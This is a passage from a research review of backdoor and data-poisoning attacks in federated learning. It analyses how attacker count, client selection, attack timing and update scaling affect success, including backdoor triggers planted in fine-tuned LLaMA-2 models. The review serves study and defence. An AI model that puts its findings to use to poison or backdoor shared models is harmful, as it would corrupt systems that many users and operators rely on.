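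With 1% of clients compromised, CollaPois had an average ASR 25.6% higher on the sentiment task than data poisoning, the best baseline. On FEMNIST its ASR averaged 91%. The number of attackers was the same, so the gain comes from what the clients sent, but not necessarily from the alignment of their updates. CollaPois also trains X on the pooled data of all the compromised clients, and the step from the shared model to X may be longer than an ordinary local update. A fairer test would give each attacker its own target model, trained on its own data, and match the length of the updates.

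The absolute success rates should also be read with caution, because Lai and colleagues' formula for ASR includes test inputs whose correct label is already the attacker's target. The tweets are labeled either positive or negative, so an accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of around 50% if the labels are evenly split. The problem is worse for individual clients, since one whose data belong mostly to the target class would have a high ASR without any attack. Comparisons between attacks are less affected, because the same baseline applies to every attack.

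Differences between clients' data mattered much less than the theorem suggests. The ASR was 83.3% when clients' data differed most (a Dirichlet alpha of 0.01), 80.0% at an alpha of 1, and 79.9% at an alpha of 100. With MetaFed, one of the personalised methods, the trend reversed slightly.

When a smaller share of clients is compromised, the paper's headline figures describe only the most affected honest clients. Across datasets and server defences, the ASR in the top quarter averaged 86% with 0.5% of clients compromised and 75% with 0.1%. Lai and colleagues rank clients by the sum of clean accuracy and ASR, so they select this group partly on the outcome. The average over all clients was lower. The ASR also varied widely between clients in the same run. On FEMNIST, it was 98% for the most affected 1% of clients and 32% for the bottom half. Clients whose mix of labels resembled the attackers'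 pooled data were the most vulnerable, though this may be partly due to how the paper measures ASR.

These shares correspond to few malicious updates. On the sentiment task, 0.1% is five clients, which together send about one update every 20 rounds. Each update closes about 1.7% of the remaining gap to X, because the average includes roughly 56 clients. After 1,000 rounds and 50 malicious updates, the model would have moved a little under 60% of the way to X, provided honest clients never pulled it back. The attack therefore relies on many small steps in a constant direction. The FEMNIST numbers are less clear because the paper gives 0.5% of 3,400 clients as seven, when it should be 17.

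Lai and colleagues also report that the ASR of CollaPois fell by 1% over 40 rounds, compared with 40% for model replacement. Lian and colleagues list CollaPois among the studies with no reported period of purely honest training, so the small drop may be due as much to attackers continuing to renew the backdoor as to the backdoor lasting without them.

### Attackers with different backdoors

So far we have assumed that the attackers want the same backdoor. Several studies have instead given each attacker its own trigger and target class, either because the attackers are independent or because one attacker wants several backdoors. In the toy model, these updates would be roughly orthogonal, so the attackers would lose the benefit of alignment without harming each other. In the experiments, the effect ranges from slightly weaker attacks to complete failure.

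Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested up to eight independent attackers, each with its own target class and its own 24-pixel patch in the top-left corner of the image. The attackers joined every round and did not scale their updates. With ten clients per round, eight attackers supplied 80% of the updates in each average.

The average ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 61% with one attacker to 77% with eight because the later attackers had more effective triggers, not because the attackers helped each other. The first attacker's ASR was 61% alone, 32% with three attackers and 56% with eight. A better comparison uses the same eight triggers, first one at a time and then all together.

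| Dataset | Average ASR, one attacker at a time | Average ASR, eight attackers together |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99% | 85% |
| MNIST (digits) | 97% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 77% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94% | 0.02% |

By this measure the attackers interfered with each other on all four datasets. The loss on CIFAR-10 may be noise, because the first trigger alone reached 61% in one set of runs, while every trigger reached at least 74% in another. The collapse on Tiny ImageNet is far too large to be noise. With three attackers, the first kept an ASR of 90% while the other two had 4% and 2%, and with eight they all failed. Clean accuracy also fell, from 52% with one attacker to 38% with eight. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network could not learn 200 classes and several backdoors at once.

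The same study shows why attackers with different aims cannot split the scaling factor for full model replacement among themselves. In one experiment, eight attackers each scaled their update by 12.5, an eighth of that factor. Averaging these updates moves the shared model towards the mean of eight different backdoored models. After 100 rounds, the average attack success rate was about 90% on the two easier datasets but 9% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy had dropped to 20%.

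#### One attacker wins

*Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger interference on CIFAR-10. Three attackers with different target classes took part whenever the server selected them during a 100-round window. The server chose ten of 100 clients at random each round. With ordinary data poisoning, the attackers' average ASR was 32% and the best and worst were 88 points apart, so one backdoor worked and the other two almost entirely failed. Neurotoxin raised the average to 53%, but the gap was still 90 points.

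Li and colleagues explain this by how the network represents triggered images. A classifier first turns an image into a list of features, then assigns a label based on them. Standard backdoors tend to give triggered images features unlike those of any normal class. If two attackers' triggered images end up in the same unusual region, the final layer cannot separate them and gives both the target label of whichever attacker currently dominates the model. In plots of the features, the triggered images of different attackers overlapped, which supports this account.

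Two attacks avoided the conflict. A3FL, which uses an adaptive trigger, had an average ASR of 99.5% with three attackers, and Li and colleagues' own attack, Mirage, also reached 99.5%. Mirage fits each trigger so that, to the network, triggered images resemble genuine members of the target class. Its average stayed above 98% with one to five attackers, and it did equally well on CIFAR-100 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. But the single-client experiments showed that fitted triggers can work partly on a model with no backdoor. Li and colleagues do not report their triggers' success on an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the attacks' success comes from backdoors that coexist and how much from triggers that would fool the model anyway.

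#### One owner, several backdoors

*Act in Collusion* (Liu, Man and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attacker who controls several clients and gives each a different trigger and target. In its attack, DMBA, each client also trains on a few of the other clients' triggered images, labelled with those clients' targets, a technique the paper calls backdoor replay. In a batch of 64 images, a client uses eight of its own triggered images, three from each of the two other clients, and 50 clean ones. For comparison, the researchers removed the replay and gave each client 14 of its own triggered images, which kept the total amount of poison the same.

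| ASR of clients 1, 2 and 3 | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7%, 100%, 4% | 97%, 94%, 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 91%, 96%, 92% |
| GTSRB | 0%, 100%, 0% | 99%, 100%, 99% |

This is unusually clean evidence for the value of coordination, because the average ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 37% to 97% with the same number of clients, malicious updates and poisoned images. Here, though, coordination resolved a conflict that the attacker had created by choosing three different backdoors.

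Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to updates that cancel during averaging. On GTSRB, the cosines between the three clients' updates were −0.11, −0.17 and −0.04 without replay, and positive with it. These values cover only the network's final layer, where some opposition is expected because raising the score of one target class for a triggered image lowers the scores of the others. The cancellation is also too weak to explain an ASR of zero, since three unit-length updates with these cosines would sum to a length of about 1.5, compared with 1.7 if they were orthogonal.

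Overwriting is a more likely cause. The clients in this experiment attacked in different rounds, so their updates were not averaged together. They also scaled their updates up, as in model replacement, and a client that replaces the shared model with one trained only on its own trigger can erase an earlier client's backdoor. Liu and colleagues report that the backdoor injected last is the one that survives, which fits this explanation. Replay would prevent the overwriting because each client also trains on the other backdoors before sending its update.

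#### Why the results differ

The schedule of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement between the three papers. When Nguyen and colleagues' attackers joined every round, each average contained all the triggers, which is close to training on them jointly. Three attackers on CIFAR-10 then had ASRs of 32%, 81% and 78%. With Li and colleagues' random selection and Liu and colleagues' separate attack rounds, often only one attacker was updating the model at a time, and one backdoor usually dominated. No study has varied only the schedule, so this explanation is an inference.

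The similarity of the triggers also matters. When Liu and colleagues gave clients the same trigger but different target classes, two of the three backdoors had an ASR of 0% even with replay. This is unavoidable because a model can give an image only one label. With distinct triggers, several clients could share a target class without lowering the ASR. Triggers that differed only in transparency were unreliable, and one of the three had an ASR of 3% on GTSRB. With replay, plain triangles in different positions worked about as well as DMBA's more elaborate triggers, with an average ASR on CIFAR-10 of 95%, compared with 96% for DMBA.

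Attackers who poison one central dataset can also interfere with one another, or occasionally help, even though no server averages their updates. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021), each attacker's success dropped as soon as others poisoned the data at the same rate, and everyone's success dropped when they all added more poison. By contrast, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes models that learned several types of backdoor at once on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. One of them, a single-pixel trigger, failed on GTSRB when it was the only attack, but its success rate exceeded 90% when others were present.

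Even a coordinated attack eventually weakens as it adds more backdoors. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the average attack success rate (ASR) stayed around 90% or higher with up to nine malicious clients, each with its own backdoor. With 12 to 15 clients, ASR fell to about 80% and clean accuracy dropped substantially. With 18, the backdoors failed and the model became almost useless. They point to the network's limited capacity, but the mix of images in each training batch may matter just as much. If each client keeps using eight of its own triggered images and three from every other client, 18 clients leave only five clean images in a batch of 64.

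## How does the fraction of clients selected each round change the attack?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided how many attackers joined a round. In a deployed federation, the server picks the clients, so the attacker chooses how many clients to compromise but not how many of them are selected together, or in which rounds.

### How many attackers does a round contain?

If the server picks n of the N clients at random and M of them are compromised, the number of attackers in the round, m, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

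$$P(m = i) = \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{N-M}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator counts the selections with exactly i attackers and n − i honest clients, and the denominator counts all possible selections. With 100 clients, four of them compromised, and ten selected per round, the formula gives these values.

| Attackers in the round, m | Probability | Expected rounds out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% | 130 |
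| 1 | 30.0% | 60 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.28% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.005% | 0.01 |

All four attackers are selected in the same round about once in 18,700 rounds, which is longer than a typical training run. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) gives the chance that an event with probability P per round happens at least once in W independent rounds as 1 − (1 − P)^W. By this formula, the chance that all four are selected together at least once is 1% over 200 rounds and 41% over 10,000. Even two attackers are selected together in only one round out of 20, so under random selection the attackers in a group of this size mostly act alone.

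Over 200 rounds, the four attackers together send about 80 updates and a lone attacker sends about 20. These totals vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 8 for the group and 4 for the lone attacker, so a lone attacker could easily send 12 updates in one run and 28 in another. Someone who runs an experiment with only one random seed can mistake this variation for a difference between attacks.

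The chance that a round includes at least one attacker rises quickly with both the number of malicious clients (M) and the number of clients selected (n). In an example from *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), five of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 20 each round, so 68% of rounds include an attacker.

### More clients per round, same share of the average

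The number of clients selected each round does not change the attackers' expected share of the updates. If the server randomly selects n of N clients, M of which are attackers, a round contains nM/N attackers on average, so their expected share is M/N for any n. For example, if the server selects 50 of 100 clients instead of 10, each attacker sends five times as many updates on average, but each update has a weight of 1/50 instead of 1/10.

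| Four attackers among 100 clients | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with at least one attacker | 35% | 94% | 100% |
| Weight of one attacker's update | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Expected malicious share of the average | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 5.9 points | 2.0 points | 0 |
| Largest possible share | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| Malicious updates in 200 rounds, U | 80 | 400 | 800 |
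| Cumulative weight, Ω (of 200) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When each round selects few clients, the attackers make occasional strong pushes on the model, and when it selects many, they make frequent weak ones, but the total push is the same.

Lachnit and Karame reach a similar conclusion about the total. They model federated averaging with one malicious group and one honest group, each weighted by its share of all clients, and neither N nor n appears in their equation. But the equation applies the average share in every round, so it leaves out the variation between rounds. They also describe an indirect effect of a very large N, which leaves each client with so little data that its model overfits.

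Maric and Abbas put the variance of the malicious share at about q(1 − q)/n, where q = M/N. This approximation works well when the server selects a small fraction of the clients. The exact formula also multiplies by (N − n)/(N − 1), so the variance is zero when every client takes part. At n = 50 in the example, the approximation gives a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, while the exact formula gives 2.0. This variation matters particularly for robust aggregation rules, which tolerate only a limited share of attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives an upper bound on the chance of exceeding such a limit, and the bound falls exponentially with n.

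#### When the cancellation fails

The cancellation assumes that attackers don't adjust their updates to n, but in model replacement they do. An attacker that multiplies its update by n/η can replace the shared model in a single round, whatever the value of n, so a larger n gives the attackers more opportunities. In the example, they could replace the model in 94% of rounds at n = 50, against 35% at n = 10. But with a server rate of 1, they would need a scaling factor of 50 instead of 10, which makes the updates easier to spot.

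If the server limits every update to length C, n cancels out again. Each malicious update moves the model by at most ηC/n, and each round has nM/N of them on average, so on average the attackers can move the model by at most ηCM/N per round.

#### The same share in a much larger federation

The selection fraction n/N matters a great deal if the number of compromised clients, M, is fixed, because they send MnT/N updates on average over T rounds. If their share, M/N, is fixed instead, n/N hardly matters in a large federation, because the distribution of m, the number of compromised clients selected in a round, depends almost entirely on n and M/N.

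In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the sentiment task has 660,120 clients, and the server selects 50 of them (0.008%) per round. With 10% of the clients compromised, about five malicious updates arrive each round, or roughly 1,000 over the 200-round attack, nearly all from different clients. With model replacement, the attack success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. An attacker with only four clients in the same federation would wait about 3,300 rounds on average for one of them to be selected.

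A small selection fraction therefore protects against an attacker with a few clients, but not against one who controls a fixed percentage of all clients. This leaves open whether anyone could control 66,000 clients.

### Strong rare pushes or weak frequent ones?

Honest training erodes a backdoor between attacks, so the timing of the pushes could matter even when their total does not. The earlier estimate of how repeated attacks build up a backdoor can be extended to random selection. Let p be the backdoor's progress, from 0 for the clean model to 1 for the attacker's target. In each round, honest training undoes a fraction δ of the progress, and the attackers then close a share s = m/n of the remaining gap:

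$$p_{t+1} = (1 - s_t)(1-\delta)\,p_t + s_t$$

The server draws new clients each round, so $s_t$ doesn't depend on $p_t$, and the long-run average of the progress is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{q}{q + \delta - q\delta}, \qquad q = \frac{M}{N}$$

The attack's average progress again does not depend on the number of clients selected per round. With four attackers among 100 clients, the average is 81% if honest training undoes 1% per round and 29% if it undoes 10%, whether each round selects ten clients or 50.

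The swings around the average do depend on n. With the faster fading, the standard deviation of the progress is about 9 points with ten clients per round and 3 points with 50. Whether these swings help the attacker depends on how much progress the backdoor needs to work. If the average is 29% and the backdoor needs 40%, it will work occasionally with small rounds and almost never with large ones. If it needs only 20%, it will fail occasionally with small rounds and almost never fail with large ones. Small rounds would thus favour attackers too weak to keep a backdoor working, and large rounds would favour stronger ones.

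*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found some evidence of such swings in a simpler attack without a trigger, in which compromised clients mislabel examples of one class. The model recognised that class better when a round contained fewer attackers than the round before, and worse when it contained more. The experiments also suggested that the model could recover substantially within a few rounds if the number of attackers fell far enough.

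Results from Dao and colleagues give a weaker hint about backdoors. They report both the highest ASR in each experiment and the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. With a fixed trigger, the highest ASR exceeded the average by 12 points on CIFAR-10, where the server selected ten clients per round, and by 3 points on FEMNIST, where it selected 30. But the datasets and networks also differed, and for the adaptive attack A3FL the gap was only about one point on both datasets.

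### Replacing random selection with a fixed schedule

Many experiments remove this randomness by having one attacker take part every f rounds. Sun and colleagues set f = N/(nM), so that the fixed schedule delivered as many malicious updates on average as random selection would. They found little difference between the two methods in their handwriting experiments.

In these experiments, the attacker tried to make the model classify 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s, using model replacement with and without a limit on the norm of the updates.

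The two methods gave similar results even though they deliver the updates very differently. With 3.3% of writers compromised, the fixed schedule put one attacker in every round. By the hypergeometric formula, random selection would put no attacker in 36% of rounds and two or more in 26%. Attackers in the same round divided the scaled update between them, so two achieved no more than one would have. This may partly explain the fixed schedule's slight advantage.

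The share of compromised writers mattered much more than the schedule. The attack weakened when that share fell below 1%, but this threshold applies to rounds of 30 clients. At 1%, about 26% of such rounds contain an attacker. If a server selected 1,000 phones per round, compromising 0.03% of phones, or 3,000 out of ten million, would put an attacker in the same fraction of rounds. An attacker who could scale each update a thousandfold might then succeed with a share far below 1%. If the server limited the length of updates, the percentage of compromised phones would matter again.

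*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) explains that researchers like fixed schedules because they reduce variance and make comparisons between methods easier to interpret. It justifies them by assuming that each round has at most one attacker and that the federation is much larger than the number of attackers. Under these assumptions, the number of rounds until the next attacker follows a geometric distribution, and the fixed schedule replaces this random number with a constant.

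The constant doesn't reflect the long waits between selections, when a backdoor fades most. A lone client with a 10% chance of selection waits ten rounds on average, but 12% of its waits last more than 20. Over 200 rounds, it would have about two waits that long. With four attackers, the wait until any one of them is selected would exceed ten rounds about once in that period, and would hardly ever exceed 20.

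A fixed schedule can also make it unclear how many clients the attacker would need under random selection. According to the settings that Lachnit and Karame collected, the IBA experiments discussed earlier had 200 clients, of which the server selected ten per round, and an attacker took part in every tenth round. Random selection would pick a single client only once every 20 rounds on average, so this schedule corresponds to two compromised clients. The Neurotoxin experiments put one attacker in every round, with ten clients selected out of 1,000. Under random selection, an attacker would need 100 clients to match that rate.

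### Experiments that change the timing

Several studies vary the interval between attacks. The attack in *Venomancer* (2024) uses a faint trigger and lets the attacker choose the target class on demand. Attacking every tenth round instead of every round reduced its backdoor accuracy only from 99.8% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 91.0% on Fashion-MNIST. With an attack every round, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.3%, about three points lower than with an attack every second round.

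In *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), where clients adapt the shared model to their own data, the attack worked at attack intervals of up to eight rounds, but its success dropped sharply at 16. Scaling up the updates made it much more durable. In *POLAR* (2025), which tested intervals of one to five rounds, longer intervals lowered the success of every attack tested, though POLAR's own attack lost little against two server defences.

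In these experiments, an attacker who takes part in every tenth round also sends a tenth as many updates as one who takes part in every round, so the results don't show whether the attack is weaker because of the longer gaps between updates or because there are fewer of them. A better test would keep the total number of updates fixed and change only how they are spread across rounds.

#### Eighty updates in 200 rounds or in 20

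Lian and colleagues ran nearly this test with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. Four of the clients were attackers, who all used the complete trigger and did not scale their updates. In one version, the server sampled the attackers like any other client for 200 rounds, which gives 80 malicious updates on average. In the other, the researchers included all four attackers in each of 20 rounds, which gives exactly 80. The cumulative weight was also the same on average, but the malicious share per round was about 4% in the first version and 40% in the second. Both versions then had 100 rounds of honest training. The table gives the average ASR in percent over five runs.

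| Dataset and network | End of attack, random | End of attack, forced | 100 rounds later, random | 100 rounds later, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 92.0 | 53.2 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 60.8 | 35.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 94.4 | 98.5 | 79.3 | 43.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 97.8 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 85.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 92.0 | 95.8 | 67.3 | 30.0 |

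Sending the updates in consecutive rounds raised the ASR at the end of the attack by 2 to 7 points, but lowered the ASR measured 100 honest rounds later by 11 to 37 points. A study that forces attackers into consecutive rounds and measures ASR immediately afterwards will therefore overstate the long-run effect of the same number of updates.

The simple fading model does not predict this. It assumes that honest training undoes the same fraction of the backdoor in every round, so the attack that was ahead at the end should have stayed ahead. A backdoor built over 200 rounds seems to fade more slowly than one built in 20. This may be because honest training during the longer attack removes the parts of the backdoor that conflict with the main task, while attackers repeatedly reinforce what remains. Lian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the runs with random selection also had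 180 more rounds of training.

For a lone attacker, packing appearances into consecutive rounds had a larger immediate effect. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASR at the end of the window was 74% with 20 consecutive appearances and 52% with about 20 scattered ones. Some of this difference comes from the timing of the measurement. A randomly selected lone attacker makes its last appearance about nine rounds before the end of the window on average, so the backdoor has begun to fade by then. With four attackers, the average delay is about two rounds. After 100 honest rounds, the lone attacker's ASR was about 16% with forced participation and 17% with random selection.

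#### One update each

In its main experiments, *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) has each attacker send one scaled update, rather than forcing the same few malicious clients into consecutive rounds. It argues that random selection would rarely pick the same few clients round after round, and that their constant presence might alert the server.

This is more realistic, but the attackers still need some luck to all be selected within a few rounds. If the server selects ten of 100 clients at random each round, four attackers need about 20 rounds on average before each has been selected at least once. Fourteen attackers, the default number in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, need about 31. When Lian and colleagues reproduced a common single-update schedule, their four attackers took their turns in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7.

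Random selection can do more to weaken an attack that needs several malicious clients in the same round. Dao and colleagues attribute the poor results of the split-trigger attack DBA in their benchmark to random selection.

### When selection is not uniform

All these calculations assume that every client has the same chance of taking part. Phones drop in and out of a federation, though, and an attacker can keep its devices online. Maric and Abbas, who study networks that include satellites, give a formula for this case. If compromised clients take part with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$, the expected malicious share is roughly

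$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{M p_B}{M p_B + (N-M)\,p_H}$$

Suppose four of 100 devices are compromised and always available, while the honest devices are available 20% of the time. In a typical round, about 19 honest devices and all four compromised ones are online, so the malicious share is 17% instead of 4%. If the server selects ten of the available devices, it picks 1.7 attackers per round on average instead of 0.4. This gives the attacker about as much influence as compromising 17 devices would if all 100 were equally likely to be selected.

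The number of clients in a round may also vary. If only five clients report back, one malicious update has a weight of 20%. An attacker who can tell when participation is low could send malicious updates only in those rounds. Maric and Abbas regard this as a more serious threat than chance variation. They suggest that the server skip rounds with too few clients, or limit the weight of clients that take part unusually often.

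### What the published experiments leave out

Few studies vary the selection fraction. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of multi-client backdoors, and their tables list two that vary it, one between 10% and 100% and the other between 30% and 100%. The fraction does differ widely across studies. Lachnit and Karame compiled the settings of fifteen attack papers, and the fraction ranged from 1% to 100% in those where they could determine it. Eight of the papers used a fixed pool of compromised clients, and seven used a fixed attack frequency.

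Four of the fifteen selected every client in every round, so chance did not affect which clients took part. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did the same in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, explaining that they were testing a defence that acts after training and wanted the attack to succeed quickly and reliably. This suits their purpose, but we can learn little from their results about how many clients an attacker would need when only some are selected each round.

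Lian and colleagues found that seven of the nineteen studies either omitted a figure needed to work out how many attackers entered each round or gave contradictory figures. Of the fifteen papers in their sample that use DBA as a standard test, only two state that they sampled the attackers at random.

Forcing a client into every round multiplies its number of updates by N/n, which is a factor of 100 if the server selects n = 10 of N = 1,000 clients. Simulation software can also make the number of attackers unclear. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* set the proportion of malicious clients in its simulations, which used the open-source framework Flower, but a client that behaved honestly in one round could become malicious in a later one. Over enough rounds, most of the federation could therefore act maliciously at least once, even with the proportion set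 to 20%.

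## How quickly does attack success rise with the number of attackers?

The selection formulas predict how many malicious updates reach the server, but not how often the resulting model gives the attacker's output. Measuring that requires experiments that vary only the number of attackers, and there are few of them. In experiments that fine-tuned language models, Chen and colleagues compared one to four compromised clients among ten, and Zhao and colleagues varied how many of ten honest clients held poisoned data. For images, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD*, put one to four attackers into each round of ten clients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, compromised 10%, 15% and 25% of 200 clients. The oldest comparison is the word-prediction experiment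 of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The table gives the results without any server defence.

| Study and task | Attack | N | n | Compromised clients, M | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, insulting answers | Poisoned data, updates scaled by 1.2 (average of five triggers) | 10 | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 16, 38, 68 |
| Zhao and colleagues, question answering | Honest clients with poisoned data | 10 | 10 | 1 to 4 | under 1 to over 60 |
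| Lin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Repeated attack for ten rounds | – | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 in each round | 69, 82, 84, 86 |
| Wang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | Trigger fitted to the model | 200 | 10 | 20, 30, 50 | high at 20, near 100 at 30 and 50 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word prediction | Model replacement | 83,293 | 100 | 8 | 50 |
| Same task | Data poisoning | 83,293 | 100 | 400 | 50 |

Lin and colleagues fixed the number of attackers per round, so N has no direct effect on their results. Most of the figures fit an S-shaped curve, in which the first attackers have little effect, then attack success rises steeply and levels off. But most of the studies cover only one part of that curve.

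### Language models: a jump at the third client

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, every client took part in every round, so the number of attackers per round equaled the number of compromised clients. The attackers poisoned half of their data. The next table shows the ASR in percent for each trigger on LLaMA-2. The figures for four attackers come from the paper's main experiment.

| Trigger | 1 attacker | 2 | 3 | 4 |
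|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" at a random place | 13 | 15 | 73 | 71 |
| "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 37 | 24 | 62 | 92 |
| Any one of those three words | 0 | 2 | 20 | 53 |
| "Current year: 2024" at the start | 0 | 2 | 31 | 44 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 0 | 36 | 4 | 81 |

For "BadMagic", the second attacker had no measurable effect. The test used only about 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of three to four points, and 13% and 15% are indistinguishable. The third attacker raised the success rate to 73%, an increase far larger than the standard error, and the fourth brought no further gain.

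The other triggers show a less regular pattern. Attack success for "Discussing OpenAI" went from 36% with two attackers to 4% with three and 81% with four. Sampling of test prompts cannot explain swings this large, so training runs must be able to differ greatly for reasons other than the number of attackers. With three attackers, the model was no more insulting with the trigger than without it (4% against 5%), so that run planted no backdoor. The averages over five triggers are more reliable than the result for any single trigger, and they rise steadily with the number of attackers, with no sharp threshold.

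Chen and colleagues found that scaling malicious updates by a factor of only 2 made the fine-tuned model collapse into repeating "2024". Model replacement, which might otherwise make up for having too few clients, needs a factor of 10 when the attacker controls one client among ten. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the attacker therefore has to rely on the number of clients much more than attackers of image classifiers do.

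Attack success also depends on the model. With four attackers, the success rate averaged across the five triggers was 68% on LLaMA-2, but 34% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Mistral, two other open models of about the same size. Chen and colleagues varied the number of attackers only on LLaMA-2, so the jump at three attackers may come later on the other two models, or not at all. Differences between the clients' data mattered less. On LLaMA-2, the four-attacker average was 56% when the clients' data differed widely (a Dirichlet alpha of 0.1) and 73% when it was nearly uniform (an alpha of 100).

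### The backdoor as a signal in the average

Zhao and colleagues explain their own steep rise by treating the backdoor as a signal. All the affected clients learn the same link between trigger and output, so that part of their updates points the same way and adds up, as in the toy model of aligned updates. To measure it, they subtract the mean update of the clean clients from the mean update of the affected ones. The direction of the difference, $\hat v$, serves as an estimate of the backdoor direction. Their backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) compares the part of the averaged update Δ that lies along this direction with the rest of it:

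$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\|\text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta)\|^2}{\|\Delta - \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta)\|^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the averaged update is at 45 degrees to the backdoor direction, and a ratio of 0 means the two are at right angles. Only an experimenter who knows which clients hold poisoned data can compute the ratio.

During training the ratio rose quickly, peaked, and then declined slowly. The ratio can fall even while the backdoor remains, because once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce hardly any error and the affected clients' updates look like everyone else's. With more affected clients the peak came earlier, and up to about half of the clients it was also higher. Beyond half, the measured peak fell, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the few remaining clean clients being an unreliable reference. That seems right, because the backdoor was strongest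 when every client held poisoned data.

Zhao and colleagues' model predicts that the ratio grows in proportion to q, the share of affected clients, as long as q is below one half. The definition suggests something steeper. If all clients have equal weight, the averaged update is exactly

$$\Delta = \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} + q\,(\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}})$$

If the clean mean also lies at right angles to the difference, this gives

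$$\text{BSNR} = q^2\,\frac{\|\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\|^2}{\|\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\|^2}$$

Going from one affected client to four would then multiply the ratio by 16 instead of 4. The measured peaks rose nearly linearly, so some part of this calculation is wrong. The difference between the two groups may shrink as q grows, because the shared model learns the backdoor sooner.

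The attack success rate (ASR) does not closely follow the ratio. It rose more than sixtyfold as the number of affected clients went from one to four. A model outputs the attacker's answer only once the backdoor outweighs the ordinary answer, so its parameters can change steadily while the ASR stays near zero and then climbs within a narrow range.

### More clients or more poison in each?

An attacker can also strengthen the attack by poisoning more of each client's data. Zhao and colleagues searched, in steps of one percentage point, for the smallest share of poisoned data that gave an attack success rate of 60%. This share fell as more clients held poisoned data.

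Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that poison works better when it is spread over more clients. Poisoning 2% of the data of all ten clients gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%. Poisoning 10% of the data of four clients gave just over 60%, even though this was about 4% of the total data, twice as much. An attacker with fewer clients may therefore be unable to compensate by poisoning more of each client's data.

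In the second comparison, Chen and colleagues also varied the poisoned share, apparently with their usual four attackers. The figures below assume that all clients hold the same amount of data.

| Poisoned share of all data | Attackers | ASR, average of five triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2, each poisoning 50% of its data | 16% |
| 8% | 4, each poisoning 20% | 28% |
| 15% | 3, each poisoning 50% | 38% |
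| 16% | 4, each poisoning 40% | 53% |

The paper's text gives 38% for four attackers at a 20% poisoning rate, but the five figures in its table average 28%. In both pairs, attack success was higher with more clients. However, two of the five triggers in the first pair did slightly worse with more clients, and much of the difference in the second pair comes from the failed "Discussing OpenAI" run with three attackers.

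A plausible reason why adding malicious clients would strengthen the attack more than adding poisoned examples is that each client's weight in the average is fixed. Once a client has learned the backdoor, more poisoned examples change its update little, but if one more of ten clients is malicious, the attackers control another tenth of the average.

### Image models: plateaus and lotteries

Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curve starts where the language-model curves end. One attacker per round reached 69% after ten rounds, and the next three added 13, 2 and 2 points. The estimate used earlier for repeated attacks gives a similar flattening. If m of ten equally weighted clients push towards the same backdoored model in every round, and honest clients do not push back, they cover

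$$1 - (1 - m/10)^{10}$$

of the distance in ten rounds. That is 65% with one attacker, 89% with two, 97% with three and 99% with four. The distance covered is not the same thing as ASR, so the resemblance is loose, but it explains why a third and fourth attacker have little left to do.

The shape of the curve also depends on when the experiment stops. On MNIST, one attacker per round had an attack success rate of 0% after ten rounds, while two or more planted the backdoor. Lin and colleagues attribute the 0% to lack of time and expect that one attacker would succeed in more rounds. In the paper's main experiment, two attackers per round reached 97% on CIFAR-10, more than the 86% that four reached in ten rounds, presumably because the attack in the main experiment lasted longer.

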